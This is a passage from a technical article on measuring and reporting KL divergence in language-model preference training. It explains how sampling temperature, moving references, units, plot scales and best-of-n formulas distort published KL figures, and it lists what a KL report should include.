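Published estimates could even rank methods in the wrong order if the responses were generated at a lower temperature but scored with the original probabilities, at temperature 1. The toy reference picks A with probability 0.8. The usual toy policy picks A with probability 0.6 and has a KL of 10.5 nats, while another policy picks A with probability 0.95 and has a KL of 9.4 nats. If both generate responses at temperature 0.7 and the scoring code uses the original probabilities, the estimates are 6.5 nats for the first policy and 14.9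 nats for the second.

The order reverses because lowering the temperature makes both policies choose A more often. Compared with the reference, A is less likely under the first policy and more likely under the second. A preference method that makes a model more certain of its preferred tokens can therefore appear to have moved the model further than it has. This error may have affected the Phi-3 results, but nothing in the paper shows that it did.

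Which method has the lower KL also depends on the choice of runs. DPO had the highest KL among each method's best settings, but a lower KL than the other methods among the top 10% of settings. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the lower figure to many DPO runs that had learned little beyond the supervised model. Anyone who reports that one method has a lower KL than another should therefore also report how the researchers chose the runs and whether the runs performed equally well.

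### References that differ or move

Lee and colleagues plot KL against win rate for DPO, ε-DPO and TR-DPO, each trained at four values of β. TR-DPO periodically updates the reference during training, either by replacing it with the current policy every 128 steps or by blending the current policy's weights into it. In their plot, both versions of TR-DPO reached higher KLs than DPO and ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL.

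Comparing the methods at equal KL makes more sense here than at equal β. During training, ε-DPO adjusts β for each pair and carries the batch average into the next step, so a run labeled β = 0.1 may have spent most of training at another value.

The comparison with TR-DPO depends on which reference Lee and colleagues used for the KL, and they don't say. It could be either the supervised model from which all the methods started or TR-DPO's latest reference, which in the version with full replacement is never more than 128 steps old. The high KLs suggest, but don't establish, that they used the supervised model, since a policy should usually be close to a recent copy of itself.

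KLs from successive references can't be added to recover the distance from the original. Suppose that the toy reference gives B a probability of 0.2, an updated reference gives it 0.3, and the final policy gives it 0.4. For 100 tokens, the divergences are:

| Distance measured | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Updated reference from original reference | 2.8 |
| Final policy from updated reference | 2.3 |
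| Final policy from original reference | 10.5 |

The two steps add up to 5.1 nats, less than half of the total. If a paper reports only the distance from the latest reference, the model can appear to have changed very little even when it is far from the original reference.

Re and colleagues measure accumulated drift in the successive Gemma-2 models by comparing each round with the initial model, and local drift by comparing it with the previous round. A DPO project with several rounds should also measure both separately and report at least the accumulated drift, because each round's reference is usually the model the previous round produced.

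KL figures measured against a fixed reference can also be confused if papers choose different starting models. A chat model's KL from its supervised version and its KL from the original pretrained model don't determine each other, because only the second includes what supervised training changed.

### Forward-KL plots

Two of the six studies also plot a forward KL, which readers could mistake for another measurement of the policy's reverse KL. Rafailov and colleagues approximate the forward KL from preferred dataset responses, as discussed earlier, and the scale of their plot is slightly uncertain. They call the plotted quantity the expected implicit reward, which they define elsewhere as β times the log-ratio, but their formula for the plot leaves out β. If the plotted values do include β, a reading of 1 on the square-root axis would mean 10 nats at β = 0.1.

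Lee and colleagues plot the forward KL of a Llama 3 model during training, and show that it grows faster when ε-DPO makes larger adjustments to β. They cite Rafailov and colleagues for the measure but don't say which responses they used to estimate it. If they used preferred responses from their training data, selection could distort the result, because a ranking model chose those responses from several that Llama 3 had generated. The curves may still correctly show that one setting moved the model faster than another. But they can't be compared with the KLs in their comparison with TR-DPO if those are reverse KLs.

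### Square roots, bits and formulas

On a √KL axis, a value of 5 means 25 nats and a value of 10 means 100 nats, so runs that look close together on the plot can differ greatly in KL.

Reading values from such a plot also introduces errors that grow with the KL. An error of 0.1 on the axis is 0.4 nats at a reading of 2, but 1 nat at a reading of 5. The sampling error behaves more simply. Under the earlier rule that the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL, the standard error of √KL is about

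1/√(2n)

for n responses, whatever the KL. With 256 responses this is 0.044, or 0.44 nats at a reading of 5. The rule ignores differences between prompts, so the true error is probably larger. Even so, reading a point from a small plot can easily add more error than the sampling did.

Squaring a published square-root KL value gives the average KL only if the researchers averaged the KL over prompts before taking the square root. For example, two prompts with KLs of 4 and 36 nats have an average KL of 20 nats. Averaging their square roots, 2 and 6, gives 4, which squares to 16 nats.

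Differences in units are easier to correct. The GPT-2 result of 6.76 nats, for example, equals 9.75 bits. Ahrabian and colleagues give no unit for their figure of 55.0. It is probably in nats, because standard training libraries use natural logarithms, but if it is in bits, it equals only 38.1 nats.

Some plots also compare trained models with best-of-n sampling, in which the reference generates n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL for best-of-n often comes from a formula,

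KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

instead of a measurement. The formula follows from looking at where the chosen response ranks among everything the reference might write. If u is the share of the reference's responses with a lower score, u is uniform for an ordinary response and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL between these two distributions is the formula above. It gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

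The best-of-n formula is exact if no two responses can tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, which is loose when the reference often gives the same response. For example, a reference that always gives the same answer has a best-of-16 KL of zero, because choosing among identical answers changes nothing. The formula also does not depend on response length or prompts. A plot that puts a DPO model's estimated KL beside a best-of-n curve therefore compares a theoretical value with a measurement that depends on sampling choices.

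### One pair of models, two published values

No two studies in the tables report numbers for exactly the same pair of models, so this example uses the toy model. Suppose two studies measure the same toy policy and reference. Study 1 samples 100-token responses at temperature 1 and reports a √KL of 3.24. Study 2 samples at temperature 0.7, stops after 48 tokens, scores the responses with the original probabilities, and reports a KL of 4.5 bits.

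| Stage of conversion | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.24 (√KL) | 4.5 (bits) |
| Converted to nats | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Both at 48 tokens | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Both at temperature 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Study 2's published figure is the larger of the two, but when both are converted to nats, its estimate is less than a third of the other. The conversion requires no further information.

To match the caps, a reader needs the per-token log-ratios from Study 1 and can then sum only the first 48 positions. Multiplying 10.5 by 48/100 works here only because the toy model has the same next-token KL everywhere. Study 2's figure can't be extended to 100 tokens because the study generated no text beyond its 48-token cap.

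The last step can't be done from the published number either, because it requires new responses at temperature 1 or importance weights on the old ones. In this example the sampler is close to the policy, so 512 weighted responses are worth about 360 sampled at temperature 1. For 500-token responses under the same models and temperature, they would be worth only about 14. If Study 2 had also used top-p, weighting couldn't recover the responses the sampler was unable to produce.

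### What a report should include

A KL figure needs the following information beside it:

- the exact checkpoints of the policy and the reference, and whether the reference changed during training
- the direction of the KL, and whether the figure is a total per response or an average per token
- the source and number of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt, and the chat template
- the temperature, top-k, top-p and any other changes to the sampler, and whether the log-probabilities include those changes
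- the response cap, the mean response length, and the share of responses that reached the cap
- the estimator, the unit, and a standard error clustered by prompt.

Most of this fits in one sentence. For the toy model, it could read: "KL(π‖π_ref) was 10.5 nats per response (standard error 0.2), estimated with k1 from one 100-token response to each of 512 prompts, sampled at temperature 1 without top-k or top-p." A paper with many runs can put the common settings in an appendix and print each run's KL, standard error and mean length in a table. Plots are useful for showing trends, but the values should also be printed as numbers.

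The sampled responses are even more useful. For each one, researchers should save the prompt, the response's token IDs, and whether it ended naturally or reached the cap. For each token, they should save the log-probability under the policy, the reference and the sampler. They can also save the exact next-token KL at each position. For 512 responses of 256 tokens, these five 4-byte numbers per token take up about 2.6 megabytes, far less than the full next-token distributions would.

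Anyone could use this file to recompute k1, per-token k3 and the Rao-Blackwell estimate, check whether their differences average to zero, and calculate a standard error. They could also find the KL at any smaller cap, compare different per-token averages, and check whether a few responses dominate the total.

Measuring KL on other prompts or with longer response caps requires the models themselves, not just saved responses. Both Tülu-3 checkpoints are public, and Re and colleagues list the exact repository names and sampling settings. Readers can therefore generate new responses to measure the KL that Re and colleagues only plotted, or to extend the measurement beyond 256 tokens.
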